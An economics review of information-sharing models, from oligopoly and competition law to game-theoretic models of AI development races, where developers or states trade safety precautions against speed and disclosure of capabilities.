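Ui and Yoshizawa's draft shows a similar contrast for contributions to a public good. Suppose four neighbours pay for work on a shared path. If they buy $S$ units of work in total, each gets a benefit of $10S - S^2$. A unit costs its buyer either 2 or 6, with equal probability. If they don't know the cost, they buy 3 units and their combined payoff averages 72. If they do know it, they buy 4 units when the cost is low and 2 when it is high, and the average falls to 70. Each neighbour bears the full cost of what he buys but gets only a quarter of the total benefit, so they cut back far too much when the cost is high. Their combined payoff is highest if they buy 4.75 units at the low cost and 4.25 at the high one.

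Suppose the cost is always 4, but the benefit to each neighbour is either $8S - S^2$ or $12S - S^2$. The neighbours again buy 3 units if they know nothing, and 2 or 4 if they know the benefit. This time, knowing the benefit raises their combined payoff from 72 to 76. In the draft's model, with three or more contributors, better public or private information about the cost always lowers welfare, while better information about the benefit always raises it.

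## Models of oligopoly: when competing firms share information

Hana and Ivo each own a mineral spring and supply the same town. Each week, before the price is known, each decides how many barrels to send. The price per barrel averages 12 dollars minus the total number of barrels, but hot weather raises it by 6 dollars and cool weather lowers it by 6, and the two are equally likely. Bottling costs nothing. Hana has a perfect weather forecast and Ivo has none. Would showing it to him benefit her, and would it benefit the town?

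Economists have studied such questions since the early 1980s for *oligopolies*, industries with so few firms that each affects the others. The answers depend on whether the firms choose quantities or prices, and on what they are uncertain about.

### Firms that choose quantities

Hana and Ivo compete by choosing quantities, which economists call *Cournot* competition after Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. If Ivo sends more barrels, the price falls and an extra barrel earns Hana less, so she sends fewer. Their quantities are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that when one firm raises its quantity, the other firm's best quantity falls.

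Let the price be $a + \theta - Q$, where $Q$ is total output and $\theta$ is $+t$ or $-t$ with equal chance. If only Hana knows $\theta$, Ivo always sends $a/3$, and her best reply is $a/3 + \theta/2$. Her forecast then raises her expected profit by $t^2/4$. If she shares it, both send $(a+\theta)/3$, and each gains $t^2/9$ compared with a town where nobody has a forecast. With $a = 12$ and $t = 6$, the average payoffs are:

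| Who knows the weather | Hana's profit | Ivo's profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Hana only | 25 | 16 | 36.5 | 77.5 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

Sharing the forecast costs Hana 5 and brings Ivo only 4. In hot weather he now sends 6 barrels instead of 4, which lowers the price when she has most to sell. In cool weather he sends 2 instead of 4, which raises the price, but she sells little then, so she gains less than she loses in hot weather. The firms' joint gain from the forecast falls from 0.250$t^2$ to 0.222$t^2$.

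The town benefits because more water arrives when people want it most. Consumers' part of the gain rises from 0.125$t^2$ to 0.222$t^2$, which outweighs the firms' loss. Hana will still keep the forecast to herself. Gal-Or (1985) proves in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that sharing nothing is the only equilibrium in a market of this kind, where each firm has its own signal of demand.

### Firms that choose prices

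Jana and Karl run restaurants on the same square. Each restaurant prints its price on a menu before the evening and serves everyone who comes. It sells $12 + \theta$ meals, minus one for every dollar of its own price and plus half a meal for every dollar of the other's. $\theta$ is +6 on the half of evenings when there is a festival and −6 on the rest. Meals cost nothing to make.

This is *Bertrand* competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who criticised Cournot's model in 1883. If Karl raises his price, some of his customers move to Jana, so she can charge more too. Their prices are *strategic complements*, since a rival's higher action raises a firm's own best action. (The meals themselves are substitutes for the diners. If the two firms sold goods that people use together, such as skis and bindings, quantities would be strategic complements and prices strategic substitutes.)

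Only Jana knows the festival dates. If she keeps them secret, Karl always charges 8, while she charges 11 on festival evenings and 5 on others. If she tells him, both charge 12 on festival evenings and 4 on others.

| Who knows the dates | Jana's profit | Karl's profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64 | 64 | 200 | 328 |
| Jana only | 73 | 64 | 186.5 | 323.5 |
| Both | 80 | 80 | 160 | 320 |

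Consumer surplus here is $\tfrac{2}{3}(q_1^2 + q_2^2 + q_1q_2)$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the numbers of meals sold. Jana gains 7 by sharing, because she loses fewer diners to Karl on festival evenings if he raises his price too. Karl gains 16, the diners lose 26.5, and total surplus falls by 3.5.

Diners do best when neither restaurant knows the dates, because the price then stays at 8 even on the evenings when they most want to eat out. An informed restaurant charges more when demand is high, whereas Hana brings more water in hot weather. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, finds the same contrast when both firms have private information. Information has positive social value when firms compete on quantity and negative social value when they compete on price, but it is always valuable to the firms.

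Sharing information between price-setting firms can still raise the combined surplus of firms and customers if their goods are close substitutes. In the restaurant example, the restaurants gain more than diners lose when each dollar added to one restaurant's price raises demand at the other by more than about 0.83 of a meal.

Most real firms choose both prices and quantities. Kreps and Scheinkman show that if firms first produce, then see each other's output and compete on price, the result is the Cournot outcome under mild assumptions about demand. A regulator therefore needs to know how easily firms can change their output after they learn about demand.

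### Costs instead of demand

News about a firm's own costs has different effects from news about demand. Suppose Hana and Ivo both know the weather, and the price is 15 minus total output. Each spring's cost per barrel is either 0 or 6, independently and with equal chance, and each owner knows only their own cost. If they keep their costs secret, an owner with low costs sends 5.5 barrels and one with high costs sends 2.5. If they reveal their costs and one is low and the other high, the low-cost owner sends 7 barrels and the other sends 1. The total is still 8 barrels, but more of it comes from the cheaper spring. Averaged over all cost combinations, sharing raises each owner's profit from 18.25 to 21.

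Consumer surplus falls slightly, from 34.25 to 33. When both costs are low, each owner now knows that the other will send a lot and so sends less, and the town gets 10 barrels instead of 11. When both are high, it gets 6 instead of 5. Consumers lose more from the missing barrel than they gain from the extra one, which comes when they are buying little. The total of consumer surplus and profits still rises, from 70.75 to 75.

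Price-setting firms do worse by revealing their costs. A restaurant that reveals a low cost prompts its rival to cut prices just when the restaurant hoped to use that low cost to win customers. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, proves that uncertainty about private costs reverses both results for common demand, so that quantity-setters share information and price-setters conceal it. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) say that firms conceal information to keep rivals' prices from moving together.

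The table gives the signs for two firms with linear demand. Each firm has its own signal, costs are independent, and the firms decide whether to share before they see their signals. The fourth column concerns one firm that discloses regardless of what its rival does, and the last three compare full sharing with no sharing.

| Firms choose | Uncertainty about | Goods | Firm that discloses | Both firms | Consumers | Total |
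|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Common demand | Substitutes | − | − (+ if goods differ enough) | + | + |
| Quantities | Common demand | Complements | + | + | + (can be − if strong complements) | + |
| Quantities | Own costs | Either | + | + | − | + |
| Prices | Common demand | Substitutes | + | + | − | − (can be + if close substitutes) |
| Prices | Common demand | Complements | − | − (+ if weak complements) | − | − |
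| Prices | Own costs | Either | − | − | − | − |

Gal-Or's and Vives's theorems give the signs for a disclosing firm, and Vives also gives the signs for the total under common demand. The other signs come from solving the same linear model.

In the table, sharing information benefits everyone only when quantity-setters sell complements and are unsure about demand. Firms' and consumers' interests often conflict, and in two cases firms clearly make the wrong choice for society. Quantity-setters keep demand information secret when sharing would help, and price-setters with fairly different products share it when secrecy would be better.

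Raith (1996) tried to reduce the many models to a few principles. Currarini and Feri explain in *Information sharing in oligopoly* that he distinguishes between what a disclosure reveals to rivals about their own profits and what it reveals about the discloser's. Informing rivals about their own prospects helps the discloser if actions are strategic complements and hurts it if they are substitutes, while informing them about the discloser's prospects always helps it. Hana's forecast does both, and the harm from the first outweighs the benefit from the second. Currarini and Feri's version of Raith's profit function has no term that multiplies one firm's cost by its rival's price, so the principle that firms gain by revealing their own prospects does not cover price-setters with uncertain costs.

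### More firms and smaller groups

If Hana shared her forecast with nine rivals instead of one, she would keep only $t^2/121$ of her gain. The ten firms together would gain $0.083t^2$, and consumers would gain $0.413t^2$. When only one firm has the information, a larger industry therefore makes open sharing more valuable to consumers and less attractive to firms.

The case for sharing is weaker if each firm has its own signal. Li's *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing* finds that firms still won't pool their signals, but the outcome approaches that of full pooling as the number of firms grows. Each firm's output reflects its own signal, and in a large market the errors in those signals average out.

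Suppose the firms can sign a contract under which nobody sees the pool without contributing. Pooling demand data is then profitable, according to Currarini and Feri, if

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} < \frac{2}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of firms, $\delta$ is the effect of a firm's own output on its price and $\varepsilon$ the effect of a rival's. Identical goods have a ratio of 1, so quantity-setters who sell them never meet the condition. Two firms meet it if the ratio is below 0.67, and ten firms only if it is below 0.18. Steeply rising production costs have the same effect as differences between products, as Kirby (1988) showed, because firms then respond less to each other.

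Pairs of firms can keep exchanging information even when the industry as a whole would not agree to share it. Suppose three water suppliers each know one independent part of demand, and each part has variance $t^2$. A part that $m$ firms know is worth $t^2/(m+1)^2$ to each of them. Each firm gains $0.25t^2$ if all three keep their parts secret, but only $0.188t^2$ if all share. Yet a firm that stops exchanging with one partner gains even less, $0.174t^2$, because it no longer learns that partner's part while the third firm still learns the part it knows. Full sharing can therefore last if firms end their exchanges one at a time, although each would gain by ending both at once.

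Firms have another reason to form a group when their signals have errors in common. Two firms that exchange signals can then predict what outsiders have seen, and so what they will do, without telling them anything. Currarini and Feri give an example with four firms selling identical goods, in which three share information and exclude the fourth. If the signals are similar enough, the three have already learned most of what the fourth knows, and none of them wants to reveal its own information to learn the rest.

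### Deciding after the news arrives

Hana prefers a policy of secrecy before she knows the weather, but she may not be able to keep to it once the forecast arrives. Suppose the forecast is a document she can show to Ivo but cannot forge, and he knows that she has it. In cool weather she would show it, because he would cut his output and her profit would rise from 1 to 4. In hot weather she would rather stay silent and earn 49 than show it and earn 36. But Ivo knows that she would have shown a cool forecast, so he infers from her silence that the weather will be hot and sends 6 barrels anyway. Hana earns an average of 20, the same as if she had promised to share everything.

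Economists call this *unravelling*, the process that made people reveal good genetic test results to insurers. A rule that prevented her from showing the forecast would leave her 5 better off and the town 3.5 worse off. Unravelling can fail if Ivo isn't sure she has a forecast, because her silence may then mean she has none.

Most of the theory, including the results in the table, assumes that firms commit to sharing or withholding information before they learn it, and that whatever they share is true. The first assumption fits a trade association that collects figures every month better than a firm deciding whether to announce a particular piece of news.

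### Sharing that leads to collusion

All these firms still compete after they share. Clarke (1983) argued that society does best when firms share information and compete, but that Cournot firms never all want to share unless they are also allowed to cooperate on strategy afterwards. A regulator who finds firms sharing could reasonably infer that they are probably colluding if their goods are identical and demand is uncertain, but the table has several rows in which honest competitors would share. Currarini and Feri add that there is little evidence about sharing in real markets because illegal exchanges are hard to observe.

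Shared records of past prices and sales can help firms catch anyone who breaks an agreement. Danish concrete prices rose after the competition authority began publishing them. Suppose sharing the forecast also lets Hana and Ivo act as a monopolist. Between them, they would send 9 barrels in hot weather and 3 in cool, and earn 45.

| What happens | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
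| Hana keeps the forecast | 41 | 36.5 | 77.5 |
| They share and compete | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| They share and collude | 45 | 22.5 | 67.5 |

Consumers gain 3.5 from sharing if Hana and Ivo compete but lose 14 if they collude. If the two would certainly have competed without sharing, then sharing benefits consumers on average only when it has less than a one-in-five chance of leading to collusion. The same threshold applies to the total. In the restaurant example, sharing hurts diners even if it never leads to collusion.

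### What competition law prohibits

Most countries' laws ban agreements to fix prices or divide markets, but firms that keep prices high merely by anticipating each other's behavior usually break no law, as a background paper by the OECD (2012) explains. Authorities therefore look at practices between these two extremes that make collusion easier, such as information exchange.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition by their object or their effect. In *Banco BPN* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that exchanging information can be a restriction by object even without an agreement on prices, so a competition authority need not prove that prices rose. The case concerned Portuguese banks that had swapped lending figures and planned loan terms. The legal risk is greatest when firms share confidential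 data about their individual future conduct, and lower when the figures are old or aggregated.

EU courts often ask whether an exchange reduces uncertainty about what rivals will do. Oxera's *Sharing too much* (2018) argues that nearly every exchange does, and that the test should be the effect on output and prices. Hana's forecast, for example, makes Ivo's output easier to predict but also gives the town more water. However, an authority seldom knows enough about demand and costs to calculate such effects, and firms can more easily follow a rule based on the kind of data exchanged.

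In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the harm from an information exchange against its benefits, unless the exchange is part of a price-fixing scheme. For three decades, firms could also rely on "safety zones", which were published for health care but applied more widely, as the American Action Forum notes in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. A survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five firms, with no firm's data making up more than a quarter of the figure by weight.

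The agencies have withdrawn those statements, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacements, and the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026) gave the public until 21 May to respond. Enforcement has continued. The Justice Department settled with Agri Stats, a company that circulated data among meat processors, and in March 2026 it filed a statement in a private case about turkey producers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

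### Safety information between AI developers

No special rule allows AI developers to exchange information for safety, and American officials have said that developers don't need one for ordinary safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for such cooperation and has invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading firms from new competitors.

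The closest official precedent is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. It says that firms can normally exchange technical details of threats, such as the signature of an attack, without raising antitrust concerns. A warning about a flaw that several AI systems share seems to belong in the same category, because it helps each developer repair its own product and need not reveal its plans. The statement doesn't cover exchanges about prices, output, costs or strategy, so it gives little protection to developers who tell each other when they will release a model or how capable it will be.

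An agreement to slow down goes further than an exchange of information. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat one as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation, and that existing statutes offer only partial protection. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recounts how the European Commission fined car makers that had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to compete on quality beyond what the law required. However, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition.

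The developers disagree about how much protection they need. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its safety talks with the other two companies need no waiver. It also describes a narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to protect exchanges about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

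Six technology companies also signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, agreeing to meet regularly and establish safety standards (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A voluntary accord cannot exempt them from the Sherman Act. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was enough or whether the agencies should issue clearer guidance.

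## Static models of AI races: what rivals know about each other's capabilities

Two teams are racing to build a powerful AI system. Each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions, but if the winner has been careless, the system may cause a disaster that harms everyone. Is the race safer if each team knows how capable the other is?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled an AI race and concluded that it is usually more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Their model is static, so each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what its rivals do.

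### Safety in equilibrium

Each team has a *capability*, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's system works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, $1-e$ if the other team's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The teams' *enmity* is $e$. When $e$ is 0, they don't care who succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Since a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions, $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

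If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same safety $s$ and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\delta$, its chance of winning rises by $\delta/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s-(1-e)s = es$. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by $\delta/2$. The gain and the loss are equal when $s = \mu/2e$.

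If each team knows only its own capability $x$, a stronger team can take more precautions. Suppose both teams set safety at a fixed fraction $a$ of capability. Each extra unit of capability then raises a team's score by $1-a$, so cutting safety by $\delta$ lets a team overtake a rival up to $\delta/(1-a)$ more capable. This raises its chance of winning by $\delta/((1-a)\mu)$, and each extra win is worth $eax$. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by $\delta$ times its existing chance of winning, $x/\mu$. The gain equals the loss when $a = 1/(1+e)$.

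If both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the capability gap, $\Delta$. The leader chooses the highest safety at which the laggard won't try to overtake it. Suppose the gap is 0.3, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.6. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the laggard stays behind. In general, the leader chooses a safety of $\Delta/e$, where $e$ is enmity.

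Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster. Safety is 1 wherever its formula exceeds 1.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\mu/2e$ | $1-\frac{\mu}{2e}$ if $\mu<2e$, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | $x/(1+e)$ | $1-\frac{2\mu}{3(1+e)}$ if $\mu<1+e$, otherwise $\frac{(1+e)^2}{3\mu^2}$ |
| Both capabilities | $\Delta/e$ | $1-\frac{\mu}{3e}$ if $\mu<e$, otherwise $\frac{e}{\mu}-\frac{e^2}{3\mu^2}$ |

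Two examples show that the order of the last two cases can change:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, $\mu$ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, $\mu$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| Their own capability | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| Both capabilities | 5/12 | 2/3 |

In the first example, a team's expected payoff is 1/2 if nobody knows either team's capability, 1/3 if each team knows only its own, and 7/24 if both capabilities are public. Each increase in information therefore has negative value for both teams and for any outsiders the disaster would harm. In the second example, making private knowledge public raises each team's payoff from 1/6 to 1/4.

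Ignorance is safest in both examples, but it is hard to bring about. Armstrong and his co-authors defend the no-information case by pointing out that researchers know their resources but not how difficult AI will be to build, so they don't know how capable they are relative to the task. But a developer with a working system can test it, and a disclosure rule can't make the developer forget the results. Such a rule should therefore be judged by comparing private knowledge with public knowledge.

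### Weak teams and close teams

With private knowledge, teams cut safety when they are weak, whereas with public knowledge they cut it when their capabilities are close. Suppose enmity is 1, so that a team with private knowledge sets its safety at half its capability. If the two capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7, the winner's safety is 0.9 with private knowledge and only 0.1 with public knowledge. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the winner's safety is 0.45 with private knowledge and 0.8 with public knowledge.

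A race with private knowledge is dangerous only if both teams are weak, since a strong team would win and take precautions. A race with public knowledge is dangerous if the teams are close in capability. As $\mu$ grows, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to $1/\mu^2$, while the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to $1/\mu$. With enmity at 1 and $\mu$ at 10, the risk is about 1 per cent with private knowledge and 10 per cent with public knowledge.

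Setting the two risks equal gives the value of $\mu$ above which publicity is the more dangerous:

| Enmity | Publicity is riskier if $\mu$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, publicity is safer unless enmity is 1, when the two risks are equal. For enmity $e$ up to about 0.62, the threshold is $((1+e)^2+e^2)/3e$. For higher enmity, the threshold falls in the range where the first of the two private-risk formulas applies, and it has no comparably simple form.

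### When the better team can lose

In this model the developer with the higher score always wins, however small the lead, so a tiny cut in safety can change the outcome from certain defeat to certain victory. Critics object that developers gain from taking risks because of this jump, and that real races seldom have one. Developers don't know in advance who will win, and the one that finishes second may still earn a great deal. If so, the critics argue, telling developers a little more about each other is unlikely to do harm.

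The jump produces odd results when enmity is 0.01. The teams hardly care who succeeds, but with $\mu$ at 0.5 and private knowledge, the chance of disaster is still 67 per cent. The weakest teams have almost no chance of winning safely, so they give up nearly all their precautions, and slightly stronger teams have to do much the same to stay ahead of them. Making capabilities public reduces the risk to 2 per cent. The benefit of publicity in the model is therefore largest where the assumption of certain victory is least plausible.

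Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They study two states and call capability minus safety a state's performance, $k$. State 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-m(k_1-k_2))}$$

where $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race. When $m$ is 0 the winner is random. When it is 5, a lead of 0.2 wins 73 per cent of the time, and when it is 20 the same lead wins 98 per cent of the time. As $m$ grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

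Decisiveness depends on how research turns into success. An earlier draft of the paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), suggests that decisiveness would be high if developers needed only to train known kinds of system with more computing power, and low if they were still searching among many possible approaches.

Luck makes the closest races safer. Without it, two states that know their capabilities are equal would take no precautions. With luck, a state that cuts its safety by $\delta$ raises its chance of winning by only $m\delta/4$, so it gains $m\delta es/4$ and still loses $\delta/2$. Each state therefore chooses a safety of $2/me$ or 1, whichever is lower.

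Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposing effects of revealing capabilities. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. They argue that the first effect comes to outweigh the second as decisiveness falls. States that know they are close quickly restore their precautions because cutting them no longer does much to secure victory. Privately informed states adjust more slowly because they never find out whether they are close.

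In their main figure, enmity is 0.9 and $\mu$ is 1.44. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. They conclude that revealing capabilities is better in the early, uncertain stages of a technology and secrecy is better near the end. They illustrate this with cases from missile, space and nuclear programmes.

However, their formula for private knowledge does not fit the contest they describe. If every state has the same capability and everyone knows this, there is nothing to reveal, so states should choose the same level of safety under no knowledge, private knowledge and public knowledge. But with enmity at 1 and decisiveness at 5, their formulas give a safety of 0.40 for both no knowledge and public knowledge, and 0.28 for private knowledge.

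The discrepancy comes from the proof in Emery and colleagues, which adds luck to the rival's capability and then has the rival choose its safety level as if it already knew the sum. In the contest as described, luck comes after both states have chosen.

Solving that contest numerically, with luck coming last, gives the following risks:

| Enmity and $\mu$ | Decisiveness | No knowledge | Private | Public |
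|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.44 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 and 1.44 | Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

In the first row, the published formula for private knowledge gives a risk of 0.40 instead of 0.30, which would be just above the public risk of 0.39, in line with the figure. With the corrected value, public knowledge is still clearly riskier at a decisiveness of 5, where the figure shows it as safer. In the other example, luck removes the advantage that public knowledge had in the 2013 model. So the critics are right that luck makes races safer, but in these examples it doesn't make public knowledge safer than private knowledge. A full comparison would need many more values of enmity, $\mu$ and decisiveness.

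The paper's formula for the threshold on $\mu$ when victory is certain is also wrong, because it has $(1+e)^3$ where the 2013 formulas give $(1+e)^2$. At an enmity of 0.9, it puts the threshold at 2.84, but the two risks are equal at 1.44.

When luck plays a large enough part in who wins, it no longer matters what anyone knows about capabilities. Suppose a state's rival takes full precautions, and the state has a probability $p$ of winning. If the state cuts its safety by $\delta$, it gains at most $mep(1-p)\delta$ from its better chance of winning and loses $p\delta$ from the greater risk of disaster. When $me$, the product of decisiveness and enmity, is 1 or less, the loss is always larger. Full safety is then an equilibrium whatever the states' capabilities are and whoever knows them. At an enmity of 0.01, this condition holds even if decisiveness is 100, so the 67 per cent risk disappears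 with only a little luck.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

The model so far assumes that only the winner's system is dangerous, but in practice both developers may test or deploy systems before the race ends. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' safety, with weight $\gamma$ on the winner's.

In the example with enmity at 1, $\mu$ at 2 and no luck or knowledge, the original model has no risk because both teams take full precautions. If the winner's weight is $\gamma$, each team chooses a safety of only $\gamma$, so the risk is 25 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.75 and 50 per cent when it is 0.5. A team that cuts its safety gets all the benefit of its better chance of winning, but its own system now accounts for only part of the resulting danger.

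The loser also tends to be the weaker state, which usually takes fewer precautions, but a weak state has more reason to be careful if its choices matter even when it loses. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations with private and public knowledge, risk still rises as the loser's weight grows from zero to a half. In a forum post about the paper, they say that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable developers, who would otherwise neglect safety. They also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

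### What else disclosure might change

Both models treat capabilities as fixed, but a detailed report can help a rival catch up. Suppose again that enmity is 1, $\mu$ is 2 and there is no luck. If publicity also lets the laggard copy half of the leader's advantage, every gap halves and the risk rises from 5/12 to 2/3. Disclosing test scores may therefore be much less dangerous than disclosing the methods that produced them.

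Publicity could also persuade a lagging team to give up. Neither model allows for this, since every team has to race with the resources it has. If a team stopped spending on the race after learning it was far behind, the leader would have one fewer rival to watch and could slow down.

Openness may also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, and they note that secrecy can undermine the trust such agreements need. In the same example, the risk is 1/3 when knowledge of capabilities is private. Making capabilities public gives a lower risk than that if it also reduces enmity from 1 to below about 0.76. So revealing capabilities could make the race safer overall even if its direct effect is harmful.

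Real rivals may also differ in enmity, or how much they mind losing. When capabilities are public and luck plays no part, only the laggard's enmity matters, because the leader chooses its level of safety to keep the laggard from overtaking. Suppose one team has an enmity of 1, the other has 0.5, and the capability gap is 0.4. The leader's safety is 0.4 if the more hostile team is behind and 0.8 if it is ahead. A report that covered capabilities but not intentions would leave a developer unsure how much safety it could choose without being overtaken.

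States also have to weigh a rival's success against the harm from a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) revisits the 2013 finding in a model of two states that can either race or pause, where the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. In the 2013 model, a worse disaster corresponds to lower enmity. If a state values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9, its enmity is 0.1. In the model with luck, full safety is then an equilibrium if decisiveness is 10 or less, regardless of what the states know.

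### More rivals and unequal stakes

With more than two teams, making capabilities public may add little to the danger. For $n$ teams, safety in the 2013 model is $\mu/(en)$ with no knowledge, $x/(1+e(n-1))$ with private knowledge, and still $\Delta/e$ with public knowledge, where $\Delta$ is now the gap between the top two teams. If five teams race with enmity at 1 and $\mu$ at 2, the average risk is 0.60 with no knowledge and 0.67 with either private or public knowledge. Each team already expects at least one strong rival, so learning the others' exact capabilities makes little difference to the average risk.

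In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studies rivals who all use their technology and compete for a prize if they survive. The chance of a catastrophe depends on the least careful player. Being more careful than the others therefore lowers a player's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium everyone matches the least careful player. Their shared level of care depends only on how much the player with the most to gain values the prize.

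Let $\pi$ be that player's value for the prize, as a share of what a catastrophe would cost it. If the danger rises in proportion to recklessness, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

$$\left[1+\frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+\pi/N}{\alpha\pi}\right]^{-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of players and $\alpha$ is decisiveness, measured on a different scale from $m$. With two players and $\pi$ at 0.1, the chance is 7 per cent if $\alpha$ is 3 and 42 per cent if it is 30. With five players it is 4 and 32 per cent. Two rivals are the most dangerous number as long as nobody values the prize more than avoiding catastrophe, because with more players a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins.

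Polborn assumes that the players know each other's stakes, but the formula indicates which knowledge would matter. Suppose $\alpha$ is 30 and the two players value the prize at 0.1 and 0.02. If everyone knew that the first player also valued it at only 0.02, the chance of catastrophe could fall from 42 to 13 per cent. Similar news about the second player would change nothing. Beliefs alone can also cause harm, because maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too. If each player expects the others to abandon all restraint, none can make the world safer by being careful alone.

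Adding firms can have the opposite effect when they must divide limited resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. The model does not examine what firms know about each other, so it does not show whether disclosure would be more or less dangerous in an industry with more firms.

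## Dynamic models of AI races: how quickly rivals see each other's progress

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The static models can't represent this kind of conditional pause, because no team in them can respond to another. In a dynamic model, a firm can slow down and its rival can respond by slowing down too, so the outcome depends on how long the rival takes to notice.

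### A race in which stopping is final

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms, here called North and South. Both advance their technology at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, the rate at which disaster strikes at any moment, depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms have stopped, disaster can no longer occur, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

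Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25 per cent a year. The hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 each year. A firm whose rival has stopped gains by continuing until the hazard reaches 0.5, in year 5.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past year 5. North knows that if it stops in year 5, South will stop too, because South no longer gains by going on alone. If North continues, the best it can hope for is that South stays where it is, and even then the extra profit isn't worth the risk. In this example they don't stop earlier either. If North stopped in year 3, South would carry on to year 5, so North does better to wait.

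For more general profits, the leading firm stops somewhere between two points. The earlier is where it would stop if its rival had made no progress. The later is where it would stop if its rival had progressed equally far and would go no further. In the example, both points are year 5.

Instant observation limits the race, but not to the length that is best for the firms. When both advance together, each firm's profit grows at only 25 per cent a year, so they would do best to stop together in year 2.5.

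### Slow detection

Now suppose that news of a stop reaches the rival after a random *detection lag*. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the hazard is a constant 0.55 a year and that firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. This hazard is high enough that each firm would stop at once if it knew the other had stopped.

| What happens | Value to a firm, in years of current profit |
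|---|---|
| Both stop now | 3.33 |
| Both race for ever | 1.67 |
| It stops and its rival never notices | 0.91 |

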